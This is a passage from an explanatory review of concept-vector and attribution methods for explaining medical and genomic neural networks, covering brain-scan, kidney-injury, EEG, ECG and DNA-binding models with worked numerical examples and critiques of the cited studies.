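Suppose a brain-scan model responds only to sex, and sex has a correlation of 0.6 with income. Tested alone, income explains 0.6² = 36 per cent of the variation in the activation. If we account for sex first, it explains all of the variation and income explains none.

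The ranking rule can also divide credit unfairly. If the activation is sex + 0.9 × income, with both variables on the same scale, their effects are nearly equal. But the rule ranks sex first and gives it 82 per cent of the credit, leaving 18 per cent for income. The rule also ranks the outcome with the other variables, so if a real shortcut closely tracks the diagnosis, most of the shortcut's credit could go to the diagnosis.

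Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial brain images with 100 possible concepts, of which only 15 influenced the activations. They trained 90 networks and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the logit, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). The test somewhat favours ICON because the researchers defined the correct answer as a share of the layer's variation, which ICON estimates and CAVs do not.

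A test with skin photographs is easier to interpret. The team trained ten networks, adding a microscope-lens artefact to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures. As that proportion rose, ICON's measure of the artefact's share of the importance at the logit rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. The team then audited the network that had never seen the artefact, using pictures in which the artefact increasingly accompanied melanoma. ICON attributed less than 1 per cent of the importance to the artefact in the last two layers, while a linear classifier attributed up to 12 per cent.

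Pattern-based CAVs did not solve this problem. A timestamp appeared in no training picture but often appeared with the lens in the audit pictures. Its importance score stayed at about 9 per cent with pattern-based CAVs, and varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one audit set to the next with classifier CAVs.

The team also applied ICON to networks trained on real brain scans. One identified binge drinkers with 60.0 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50, and ICON attributed its final layer mainly to sex. This led the team to retrain the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. A second network predicted a person's age. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variation in its output to true age and less than 1 per cent to the other 30 concepts, leaving 22 per cent unexplained. A linear classifier ranked employment status highest after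 age, but a statistical test found no sign that the prediction depended on it once age and seven other concepts were known.

ICON assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. If the listed concepts leave a large share of a layer unexplained, a concept could be missing from the list or the network could encode one of them nonlinearly, and ICON doesn't show which. A concept can also explain much of an early layer without affecting the output, so Rane and colleagues recommend following its share through to the logit. ICON needs a few hundred annotated cases, which a hospital could assemble. Any concept it flags still needs a direct test, such as the retraining on balanced data.

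### Gradients that hold only nearby

Even a perfect CAV can give a misleading sensitivity, because a gradient describes only a very small step. Suppose the output is 2t − t², where t is the position along the CAV. The output rises until t = 1 and then falls. For a patient at t = 0.9, the gradient is +0.2, so the patient's sensitivity counts as positive. But a step of length 1, to t = 1.9, lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.19.

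Pfau and colleagues therefore move the activation a finite distance α along the CAV and run the rest of the network again:

sensitivity = p(activation + α × CAV) − p(activation)

where p is the predicted probability. To test this, they trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which cancerous samples had higher contrast. They then changed each image's contrast by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction moved. Given two images, their method identified the more sensitive one 92 per cent of the time. Ordinary TCAV sensitivities managed 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

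The finite step may not explain most of this gap. The finite-step method reached 81 per cent even with a step of 0.1, and the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step from 0.1 to 10, which suggests that the network responded almost linearly over that range. The scoring could matter more. Pfau and colleagues describe the TCAV score in their comparison as a cosine similarity, which discards the gradient's length and with it much of the information about which images are most sensitive. TCAV did better in three other layers, at 68 to 70 per cent, but still worse than the finite-step method. An analyst can check the kidney model by comparing the gradient with the results of a few step sizes. If the sign changes, the study should report the step as well as the score.

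Larger steps can create activations that no real patient produces. Pfau and colleagues suggest a step that changes the probability by 0.001 to 0.1. No step size helps if the network encodes the concept differently for different inputs, as it seemed to do for clothing textures. On the clothing pictures, the finite-step method ranked only 64 per cent of pairs correctly.

Their replacement for the t-test is useful whichever sensitivity the analyst chooses. It shuffles the labels of the concept and comparison examples, trains a new CAV, and repeats this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose class-wide score is at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. If 10 of 500 shuffled CAVs score that far from neutral, p is 0.02, which is not significant after correcting for tests on five layers (0.05/5 = 0.01).

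The t-test found every deliberately irrelevant concept significant. For one of them, texture in pictures of great white sharks, the shuffling test reduced the share of significant results to 60 per cent. Combining the shuffling test with finite steps reduced the share to 13 per cent, or to zero after the correction for multiple tests. Some of these apparent false positives could be correct, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it identifies sharks.

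### From finding a shortcut to removing it

A team that has a CAV for a shortcut can try to remove the shortcut from the network. One method, P-ClArC, suppresses the part of each activation that lies along the CAV. Another, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on the gradient along the CAV, as in Pahde and colleagues' timestamp experiment.

Errors in the CAV carry over into the correction. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the shortcut affects only the first number. Removing everything along the correct CAV, (1, 0), leaves (0, 2). Removing everything along an inaccurate CAV, (0.8, 0.6), leaves (0.12, −0.16), which also removes almost all of the useful second number.

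Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared both methods with three others on image classifiers. They deliberately made the conditions hard, with few training images and a shortcut that almost always accompanied the class, even in the validation images used to tune each method. The methods based on explanations generally beat the two that were not. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use CAVs, was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of training images to break the link between the shortcut and the class.

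The CAV methods need labels marking which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested the methods with the true labels and with labels from an automated tool that groups images by their saliency maps. The tool struggled with complex features and with very rare exceptions to the shortcut. Because the validation set contained so few of these exceptions, it was also unreliable for choosing settings or picking the best corrected network. A hospital trying to stop its kidney model from relying on 3 a.m. blood tests would face the same difficulty. To check whether the correction had worked, it would need enough patients who had a test at that hour and stayed well, and enough who developed kidney injury after only daytime tests.

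## Concept vectors for patient records and body signals

Most tests of concept vectors have used photographs, where a concept is either in the picture or not. In a hospital stay, an infection may begin on the second day and clear up by the fifth, so an analyst building a CAV for infection has to decide which hours count as examples. Mincu and colleagues adapted TCAV to concepts that change over time, for a recurrent network that predicts kidney injury.

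### Choosing the hours and the controls

A recurrent network produces a new activation every hour, so the analyst marks a time window in which the concept develops and collects activations from that window and from control patients. The classifier can learn from the activations in the last hour of the window, those in every hour, or the difference between those in the last hour and the first.

This choice can change the CAV. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one that rises with infection and one that reflects age, and the patients with infections happen to be older than the controls. Over a three-hour window their activations average (0, 2), (1, 2) and (3, 2), while the controls stay at (0, 0). Subtracting averages gives three different vectors:

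| Training data | Infection minus control | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour | (3, 2) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Every hour | (1.33, 2) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| Last hour minus first | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

The difference vector ignores age because age doesn't change during the window. For the same reason, it would miss an infection that was already fully developed when the window began.

Better-matched controls also reduce the influence of age. Mincu and colleagues describe each patient by age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to kidney injury, and whether the patient died in hospital. They put these on a common scale, and an algorithm picks the controls that minimize the total difference between matched patients. Suppose control X differs from patient A by 0.5 and from patient B by 0.6, while control Y differs from A by 0.7 and from B by 1.7. Matching A with X, its closest control, leaves B with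 Y, for a total of 2.2. The algorithm would instead match A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.3.

The list does not include surgery, so if most patients given painkillers are recovering from an operation, a CAV for painkillers may partly represent surgery.

### Presence and influence over time

For every hour, Mincu and colleagues compute one score for the concept's presence and another for its influence. The presence score measures whether the patient's activation has moved towards the concept over the past day:

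presence = (aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄) · v / ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄‖

Here aₜ is the activation at hour t and v is the CAV. If the activation has moved by (3, 4) and the CAV is (1, 0), the score is 3/5 = 0.6, where 1 is the maximum. Because the formula uses the change in activation, it can miss an infection that has been steady for several days.

The influence score is the conceptual sensitivity, which Mincu and colleagues calculate from the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. That gradient almost vanishes when the predicted risk is very high, so the prediction for such a patient seems insensitive to every concept. The team noticed this flattening and suggests computing the scores when the predicted risk crosses the alert threshold. Using the logit would address the problem more directly.

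### A test with two planted concepts

The team first tried the method on 10,000 simulated series, each with 10 noisy variables and 100 time steps. Two concepts could each begin at a random step, after which the concept added a wave to its own five variables and switched on its own label. A three-layer LSTM learned to predict the two labels with 95 per cent accuracy, so it must have encoded both concepts. Each concept should influence only the output for its own label.

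As expected, presence was negative before a concept began and rose sharply above zero afterwards. For the second label, sensitivity to the second concept rose at the same point, while sensitivity to the first stayed close to zero throughout. The influence score thus distinguished a concept that drove the output from one that the network had encoded for another purpose.

The test was easy because the two concepts shared no variables and the team built the CAVs only from series on which the network was at least 80 per cent accurate. Even so, the classifiers for the difference vectors were right only 70 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 85 to 95 per cent for the other two strategies, and half of them were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

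### Four concepts in a kidney-injury model

The real-data model uses MIMIC-III intensive-care records from 47,296 adults, with 70,770 variables per hour. It predicts kidney injury within the next 48 hours, with an area under the curve of 0.798. The table gives the accuracy of the concept classifiers in each of the model's three layers, where chance is 50 per cent. These results are for CAVs built from every step of the last 24 hours before the injury.

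| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Influence on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 88.5% | 82.0% | 76.2% | Positive throughout |
| NSAID painkillers | 79.6% | 66.5% | 60.3% | Small |
| Antibiotics | 61.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% | Present |
| Sex | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.6% | Not tested |

The kidney-injury concept is deliberately circular because the model also predicts kidney injury, so a method that found the concept had no influence would be broken. The team also used this concept to choose between the three ways of building a CAV. When they applied the classifiers to every hour of other patients' stays, the end-point version identified only about 30 per cent of the hours from injured patients and the difference version about 40 per cent. The every-step version did better, so they used it for the other concepts.

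However, this comparison counted every hour of an injured patient's stay as an example of kidney injury, including days when the kidneys still worked normally. A classifier would score worse for correctly separating healthy days from failing ones, and better for detecting a permanent trait, such as age in the example above. The result is therefore a weak reason to prefer the every-step version.

NSAIDs are a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Patients in both groups developed kidney injury, but only those in the concept group had received an NSAID first. The CAV therefore represents what distinguishes injury after an NSAID from other kidney injury, not the danger of the drug. Across whole stays of other patients, the classifiers were only about 55 to 65 per cent accurate. Presence scores rose slightly before the injury, but were similar in control patients who had not received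 the drug. Mincu and colleagues could not tell whether the model makes little use of the drug data or the CAV represents the drug badly.

Mincu and colleagues used antibiotics as a stand-in for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and then to kidney injury. These classifiers did better than chance (p < 0.001), but they were only 61 to 65 per cent accurate, so the vector separates the two groups poorly. In one patient, the presence score rose only as the kidney injury approached, not when antibiotics began. They take this as a sign that the CAV detects more than the drug. It might also mean that the CAV partly represents general deterioration.

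No version of the classifier predicted sex better than chance. The team had included sex as a concept because an earlier kidney model with the same design performed worse for women. Sex was not among the inputs, and the new model performed about equally well for women and men, with areas under the curve of 0.862 and 0.845.

Mincu and colleagues still do not conclude that the model ignores sex, because a failed CAV cannot rule out that the model uses it. The selected patients may have been too varied for the classifier to find a common direction, or the time window may have missed the hours in which men's and women's records differ. Equal performance doesn't rule this out either, because a model can use sex and be equally accurate for men and women.

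### Two rankings with one variable in common

The same study ranked individual variables by gradient and by occlusion. Only creatinine is in the top 15 of both published lists, and in different forms. The gradient list contains its value, and the occlusion list contains the fact that staff measured it. (Mincu and colleagues also describe urea as shared, but it is missing from the gradient list.)

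Twelve of the 15 entries on the occlusion list, such as the use of a warming blanket or a dialysis catheter, come from the bedside charts. Nine entries on the gradient list are prescriptions.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the gradient ignores the size of an input and is zero where the output is flat, while occlusion measures the full effect of replacing the value. Mincu and colleagues caution that researchers have not studied either method much on records that mix sparse numbers with yes-or-no entries.

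Both lists include signs that staff were already treating failing kidneys. Three of the top occlusion entries describe dialysis, and the highest-ranked gradient entry is a vitamin that doctors give to dialysis patients. For the patient in the antibiotics example, the top ten gradient entries include the antibiotic vancomycin, heart rate and breathing rate. A doctor could guess that infection mattered, but only by considering these entries together. The occlusion list for the same patient contains no antibiotic.

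### Concepts that no single direction separates

A CAV can also fail when the network encodes the concept in separate regions of activation space. Suppose infections in surgical patients produce activations near (1, 1), and infections in other patients produce activations near (−1, −1). Stays without an infection lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations form four distinct clusters, but stays with and without an infection both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the two groups.

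Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), replace the direction with a region. They measure how close an activation h is to the concept examples and subtract its closeness to the comparison examples:

density(h) = average of κ(h, concept examples) − average of κ(h, comparison examples)

The function κ is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With κ = e^(−d²), where d is the distance, the density in the example is 0.48 at (1, 1) and −0.48 at (1, −1), so its sign separates the groups correctly. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region's boundary with a support vector classifier, which can learn curved boundaries. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region.

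"Concept Activation Regions" compares curved and flat concept boundaries in a convolutional network that labels single heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Each heartbeat is a series of 187 measurements from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The concepts were four categories that cardiologists use for abnormal beats. With 200 concept examples and 200 comparison examples, the curved boundaries identified the concepts more accurately than the flat ones, especially in later layers. TCAR scores, which use the curved boundaries, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true share of each class's heartbeats that showed a concept. The correlation was 0.74 for TCAV scores, which use the flat boundaries.

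The second comparison is not a fair test of TCAV. A TCAR score measures whether a concept is present, so it should match the share of heartbeats with the concept. A TCAV score measures the concept's influence, which can be large even when the concept is rare. The correlations also come from only two classes and four concepts, in the layer just before the output. In that layer, a two-class network's TCAV scores are usually exactly 0 or 1, as explained earlier.

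TCAR has the opposite limitation. Its calculation never uses the output, so the score would stay the same even if the last layer ignored the concept completely. A curved boundary may also find information that the rest of the network cannot use. Regions are therefore a good way to check whether a failed CAV, such as the one for sex, missed something the network encodes, but the analyst needs another test to find out whether the output depends on it.

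### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* applied TCAV to BENDR, a network of convolutional layers followed by a transformer. For its classification tasks, the study used a version without the transformer, so despite the title, the results describe the convolutional part.

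The researchers defined concepts in two ways. Some came from events that experts had labelled, such as eye movements or the abnormal discharges that accompany epilepsy. Others combined a brain area with a frequency band, for example activity between 8 and 12 hertz, called alpha, in the right motor cortex. To find examples of these, the team estimated the activity of 23 areas in each half of the brain from about 70 hours of resting recordings. They assigned each four-second window to the area whose power was furthest from its usual level:

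|power − session average| / session standard deviation

If the motor cortex has a power of 6 against an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it scores 2. If the visual cortex in the same window has a power of 15 against an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, it scores 1. The window becomes an example of motor activity because the motor cortex has the higher score. The formula ignores whether power is above or below average, so windows with unusually strong and unusually weak activity end up in the same concept. This matters because alpha activity drops when an area becomes active.

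One network distinguished real or imagined movements of the left fist from those of the right with 83 per cent accuracy. Alpha activity in the right motor cortex had a positive influence on "left fist" in all five layers tested, which is consistent with the right half of the brain controlling the left hand. Alpha activity had a negative influence or none in the left motor cortex, and none in the primary visual cortex. Eye movements had a negative influence on "left fist", perhaps because they make the recording noisier.

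A second network detected seizures with 73 per cent accuracy. Two kinds of repeated epileptic discharge had a strong positive influence in nearly all layers. A third pattern, the spike and slow wave, was significant only in the first layer.

The results make medical sense, but this mainly shows that they are plausible, because the study did not alter the recordings to check whether the outputs changed as the scores implied. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) tested five large EEG networks by altering the electrode positions and the waveforms. They found that the information a network encodes can differ from the information its predictions depend on.

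### Cardiologists' rules as concepts

Concepts are easier to define for an ECG, because cardiologists have written rules that software can apply to thousands of recordings. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) used three such rules. One is that the main spike of the heartbeat lasts longer than 120 milliseconds in a left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. They also used female sex and age over 75, two concepts unrelated to any one disease.

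The team trained two kinds of convolutional network ten times each and built ten CAVs per trained network, giving 100 scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They interpreted a result only if three conditions held:

- The concept classifier was more than 70 per cent accurate.
- The middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25.
- The confidence interval excluded 0.5.

By this standard, each rule had a positive influence on its own disease in both kinds of network and in almost every layer. Because the training was repeated, this is much stronger evidence about a network design than a test of one trained copy. But doctors diagnose a bundle branch block partly by its wide spike, so this concept is almost as circular as the kidney-injury one.

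Both kinds of network consistently associated female sex with a "normal" diagnosis, partly because normal recordings were more common among women in the data. Mincu and colleagues found no such association in hospital records, so an auditor cannot assume that a finding about sex in one kind of data holds in another.

A saliency map would have had trouble finding the rule about the spike's width, because it can highlight the spike but can't show whether its height, shape or duration matters. Wagner and colleagues also found that several popular methods highlight the tallest part of the heartbeat regardless of the task. When they trained networks to predict the height of a smaller wave, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM still highlighted mainly the main spike. The plain gradient was the only method whose maps peaked near the correct wave in all six tests.

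In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) applied TCAV to commercial software that detects a weakly pumping heart, using recordings from 681 patients. Left bundle branch block scored 0.984 in the first block of layers, and three other concepts averaged above 0.8. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer. All nine concepts were known warning signs, so only the random controls should have scored low.

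Jang and Jo (2026), two researchers at the same company, provide a more useful comparison in *ExECG*, where they tested the same four concepts on two networks. For a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the fibrillation concept scored high in every layer, while abnormal T waves scored about 0.5. For a network that estimates potassium in the blood, abnormal T waves scored high, consistent with the fact that high potassium distorts the T wave, and the other three concepts stayed near 0.5. Because the scores changed with the task, they can't simply reflect which concepts are easy to recognise.

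Most of these studies use a few public collections of recordings, and Wagner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold elsewhere. *CADENCE* (2026), which automatically extracts concepts from an ECG network, repeated part of its analysis on an outside collection and found the same group of related electrical faults.

### Tests with clinicians

A clinician assessed Mincu and colleagues' kidney concepts and results, but the team did not test whether doctors understood the scores or treated patients better with them. Later work has done little more to test explanations with users. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025), another concept-based method, leaves user evaluation to future research. *INSIGHTS* (2026) interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a network that predicts heart rate, but explained the network with example series instead of concept vectors.

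*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, published in November 2026, provides the most direct comparison. Its method learns 1,280 candidate concepts from a trained network's activations, so nobody has to define them in advance. Each concept consists of a few variables and the time windows in which it is active. A language model then labels each concept based on the patients in whom it is strongest.

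Four clinicians rated 30 of the labels, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. They also compared written explanations of predictions for 50 patients, one version based on the learned concepts and the other on integrated gradients. The majority preferred the concept version for its reasoning and its usefulness in deciding what to do, but the two versions were nearly tied on faithfulness.

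Much of the advantage came from the labels. In a comparison without them, the concepts no longer clearly beat the scores for individual cells. A language model also wrote the explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model can use its medical knowledge to produce a fluent explanation from almost any input. A clinician's approval is therefore weak evidence that the explanation describes the network.

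## Explaining models that read DNA

A network that reads DNA usually takes one-hot encoded input, the four-column table of ones and zeros described earlier. Many of these networks predict where transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off, attach to DNA. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a short pattern of letters called a motif. GATA1, for example, binds to a motif of about six letters, but its actual binding sites often differ from the ideal pattern.

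Explanations are easier to check for models that read DNA than for models that read hospital records, because a program can replace one DNA letter with another and the result is still a valid input. Biologists also have catalogues of known motifs, so they know roughly what a saliency map should highlight. The catalogues are only a partial check, because a network can predict binding accurately without using the motif.

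### Testing every mutation

In silico mutagenesis produces the most direct kind of map. A program changes one letter at a time to each of the three alternatives, runs the network on every altered sequence and subtracts the original prediction. *Basset* (2016) gives each position a loss score, the largest fall that any mutation there causes, and a gain score, the largest rise. If changing an A to C, G or T moves the logit by −0.8, −0.5 or +0.1, that position has a loss score of 0.8 and a gain score of 0.1. A run of high loss scores marks a motif that the network relies on.

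Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, call mutagenesis the gold standard for explaining single sequences in genomics. But if a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one is enough for the maximum prediction, mutating either copy alone doesn't change the prediction, so both look unimportant. Mutagenesis is also slow because, as *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* notes, a sequence of length L needs 3L extra runs of the network. That is 3,072 runs for 1,024 letters and about 3 million for the million-letter inputs of the largest models.

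Many teams therefore use DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass per reference sequence. Mutations can still help them choose a method. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues, 2022) used simulated mutations to compare seven attribution methods on networks that find where cells start translating a gene into protein. LRP performed best, but the study tested only that task.

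### From thousands of maps to a few motifs

A biologist who wants to know what a network has learned can't read a separate map for every stretch of the genome. TF-MoDISco, a tool from the group that devised DeepLIFT, summarizes the maps by cutting out short, high-scoring stretches called seqlets, grouping similar ones and averaging each group into a motif. It keeps seqlets that raise the prediction separate from those that lower it. TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in the DeepLIFT maps for BPNet, a network that predicts the binding of four transcription factors in mouse stem cells.

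The averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't measure how much a whole motif changes the prediction. Koo and Ploenzke recommend measuring that directly, by inserting the motif into many random sequences:

importance = average prediction with the motif − average prediction without it

If the average logit is −2.0 without the motif and 0.5 with it, the motif's importance is 2.5. The analyst can also insert two motifs and vary the distance between them. The BPNet team did this and found that a second Nanog motif nearby strongly enhanced the effect of the first. The result can depend on the random sequences, so *Global importance analysis* (2021) generated them in seven ways, including by shuffling the real data.

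*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAM, a method for examining one stretch of DNA in depth. SEAM usually makes 100,000 copies of the sequence, changes a random 10 per cent of the letters in each, computes a map for every copy and groups similar maps. It can group whole maps because all the copies line up, whereas TF-MoDISco groups short pieces from across the genome.

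The analyst then looks at how much each position varies within a group. A position that doesn't vary holds a letter that the group's pattern depends on. With a 10 per cent mutation rate, a position that doesn't matter has an entropy of about 0.63 bits, and a higher value suggests that the copies in the group share a broken motif. In one fruit-fly sequence, a single mutation turned a site for an activating protein into a site for a repressor, and the predicted activity fell sharply. In the human gene *PIK3R3*, two mutations together created a new motif and reversed the predicted direction in which the cell reads the gene. Either mutation alone had little effect, so mutating one letter at a time would have missed this.

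SEAM also separates the part of the map that changes between groups from a background that stays nearly constant. Subtracting the background made the motifs stand out more. At one human promoter (the stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene), the background followed the proportion of G and C letters. Seitz and colleagues think the background reflects real biology, because networks trained on two different laboratory measurements had similar backgrounds. But both measurements record how accessible the DNA is, so the networks could also share a bias. SEAM has the same weaknesses as the maps it groups, and its mutations are simulated, so their effects are predictions until someone tests them in a laboratory.

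### Subtracting what all four letters share

Each row of a DNA table adds up to 1, and it still does after a mutation, which lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1. The average of the four gradient values in a row is therefore arbitrary, like the part of the gradient that differed between the two drug models that agreed on every patient.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove it. The direction in which all four entries rise equally is n = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1. The part of a gradient G along this direction is (G · n)n, and each of its entries equals μ, the mean of the four gradient values. The correction is therefore

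corrected G = G − (G · n)n = G − (μ, μ, μ, μ)

For a gradient of (1.3, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7), G · n is 2 and the mean is 1, so the corrected gradient is (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3). The estimated effect of mutating A to C stays −0.4, because subtracting the same number from every letter's score doesn't change the differences between them. But maps usually display only the score of the letter that is present, and for an A that score falls from 1.3 to 0.3. The correction also sets a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) to zero, which would otherwise make a position look important even though it predicts no effect for any mutation there.

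The larger the angle between the gradient and the directions that real mutations can take, the more of the gradient is arbitrary. In the example, the angle is 77 degrees. In networks trained on artificial sequences, Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 per cent of positions in each map, and above 30 degrees at about 20 to 40 per cent. Larger random starting weights made the arbitrary part larger.

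To measure the benefit, they planted known motifs in 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters and trained each of four network designs 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs on three measures, for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of integrated gradients with several baselines. One measure, cosine similarity, was almost bound to improve. The four entries of the correct answer add up to zero at every position, so removing the shared part shortens the map without changing its dot product with the answer. The other two measures compare scores inside and outside the motifs and could have got worse, so they are better evidence.

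The real binding data had no planted motifs, so the team compared each map with the average map of 50 networks. The correction again helped most where the angle was large. Some of the published pictures show a larger benefit than is typical, because the team picked sequences with large angles and a compelling result. The team acknowledges that the effect on a map is often subtle, but the correction takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so there is little reason to leave it out. Mutagenesis doesn't need the correction, since every mutated sequence is valid DNA.

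### Equally accurate networks with different maps

The correction removes only one source of noise. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues warn in a February 2026 review, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, that a network can predict new sequences well and still give unstable gradient maps. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a network can make them even if its output changes erratically between similar sequences.

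In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) trained 390 networks on artificial sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 that met a high accuracy threshold. Among these, accuracy on new sequences did not correlate with how clearly the planted motifs stood out from the worst false highlights in their maps. A team that picks its most accurate network may therefore get one of the worst maps.

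Real data has no planted motifs, so the 2022 study scores a network on how consistently its maps highlight the same six-letter sequences. It compares how often each sequence appears in the highlighted stretches with how often it appears in the data as a whole. Noisy maps would highlight many different sequences, while maps from a network that has learned motifs should favour a few. The score roughly tracked the quality of the maps on artificial data, but a network that had learned only two motifs well could outscore one that had learned ten.

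This measures consistency between sequences for a single network. A biologist may also want to know whether a retrained copy would give the same map, but there is less evidence on that. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, report that the random starting weights often make attributions for DNA impossible to reproduce, and they address this by changing the training.

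*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) measured how much scores varied across ten trained networks whose inputs were genetic variants instead of full DNA sequences. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of the score was 38 per cent of its mean with plain gradients and about 45 per cent with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Averaging the maps of several networks would reduce this variation, but the averaged map would not describe any single network.

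### A motif that seemed to prevent its own binding

Concept vectors came to DNA models later than saliency maps. In *TPCAV*, Yang and Mahony (2026) describe their study as the first systematic attempt to apply them. They trained a separate network for each of a range of transcription factors in two kinds of human cell, a liver-cancer line and embryonic stem cells. Each network reads 1,024 letters of DNA and predicts whether its transcription factor binds within the middle 256. They made concept examples by inserting 12, 24 or 36 copies of a known motif into random stretches of the genome.

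A protein's own motif should raise its predicted binding. Ordinary TCAV usually gave the motif a positive influence, but it gave the CTCF motif a negative influence on CTCF binding in the liver cells, and did the same for NANOG in the stem cells. CTCF binding is associated with the CTCF motif in every cell type, so the negative sign for CTCF was almost certainly wrong.

Yang and Mahony traced the error to redundant units. Several units in the layer responded to the CTCF motif, and some raised the prediction while others lowered it. They illustrated this with five units that detect the same motif and have output weights of 10, 8, 3, 1 and −5. If the motif raises every unit by 1, the logit rises by 10 + 8 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 17.

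The classifier that produces the CAV ignores these output weights. It only has to detect the motif, and any of the five units will do. Suppose it relies mostly on the fifth and gives the units weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The conceptual sensitivity is then

0.2 × (10 + 8 + 3 + 1) + 1 × (−5) = 4.4 − 5 = −0.6

The units together push the output up, but TCAV gives the motif a negative effect. Scaling the CAV to length 1 would change the size of this effect but not its sign. The team used the last layer before the output, where the plain gradient is the same for every sequence, so an error like this reverses the sign for the whole class. Using a difference of means as the CAV would have weighted all five units equally and produced the correct sign.

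### How decorrelation repairs the sign

TPCAV adds a step called principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original units with new axes. The first axis is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Activations measured along these axes are uncorrelated in the sample. The method works as follows:

1. Take about ten examples of each concept, standardise their activations and find the new axes.
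2. Convert all activations to the new axes, and keep whatever the axes don't capture as a remainder.
3. Train the classifier on the converted activations to get the CAV.
4. Compute each test sequence's sensitivity as Σₖ mₖ × |zₖ − z′ₖ| × vₖ.

Here mₖ is the DeepLIFT multiplier for axis k, vₖ is the CAV's entry on that axis, and zₖ and z′ₖ are the positions of the test sequence and a baseline sequence on it. The multipliers are averages over ten random baseline sequences. The conversion is reversible, so it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

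Rotating the axes can't correct the CAV by itself. The classifier's penalty depends only on the length of its weight vector. Rotation preserves that length, so the classifier would find the same boundary. Standardising the activations, however, can move the boundary. In the five-unit example, the middle factor in step 4 corrects the CAV by measuring how far a sequence moves along each axis.

The five units rise and fall together, so sequences move only along the axis that weights them equally. The other axes contribute nothing. When every unit rises by 1, the movement along this axis is √5 = 2.24. The multiplier is 17/√5 = 7.60, and the faulty CAV's entry is 1.8/√5 = 0.80. The product of these three numbers is about +13.7, so even the faulty CAV now gives the correct sign.

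With this method, every protein's own motif had a positive influence in Yang and Mahony's networks.

### TPCAV and TF-MoDISco compared

Yang and Mahony rank motifs by how well a classifier detects each one as the number of inserted copies grows, correcting for the motif's G and C content. In most networks, the protein's own motif ranked in the top three, and TF-MoDISco gave broadly similar results. Exceptions included the network for the protein MAX in liver cells, where the matching motif ranked sixth. The ranking measures how clearly the network encodes a motif, not how strongly the motif affects the output.

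TF-MoDISco and TPCAV differ more in the signs they give motifs. TF-MoDISco listed the CTCF motif as both the strongest positive and the strongest negative pattern in both cell types, probably because the networks give negative scores to surplus copies or to the letters around them. TPCAV gives each motif one overall sign, which is easier to read. But if a second copy of a motif really does lower the prediction, the single sign omits information that TF-MoDISco's two entries contain. TF-MoDISco can also discover unknown motifs, whereas TPCAV can only test those that the analyst supplies.

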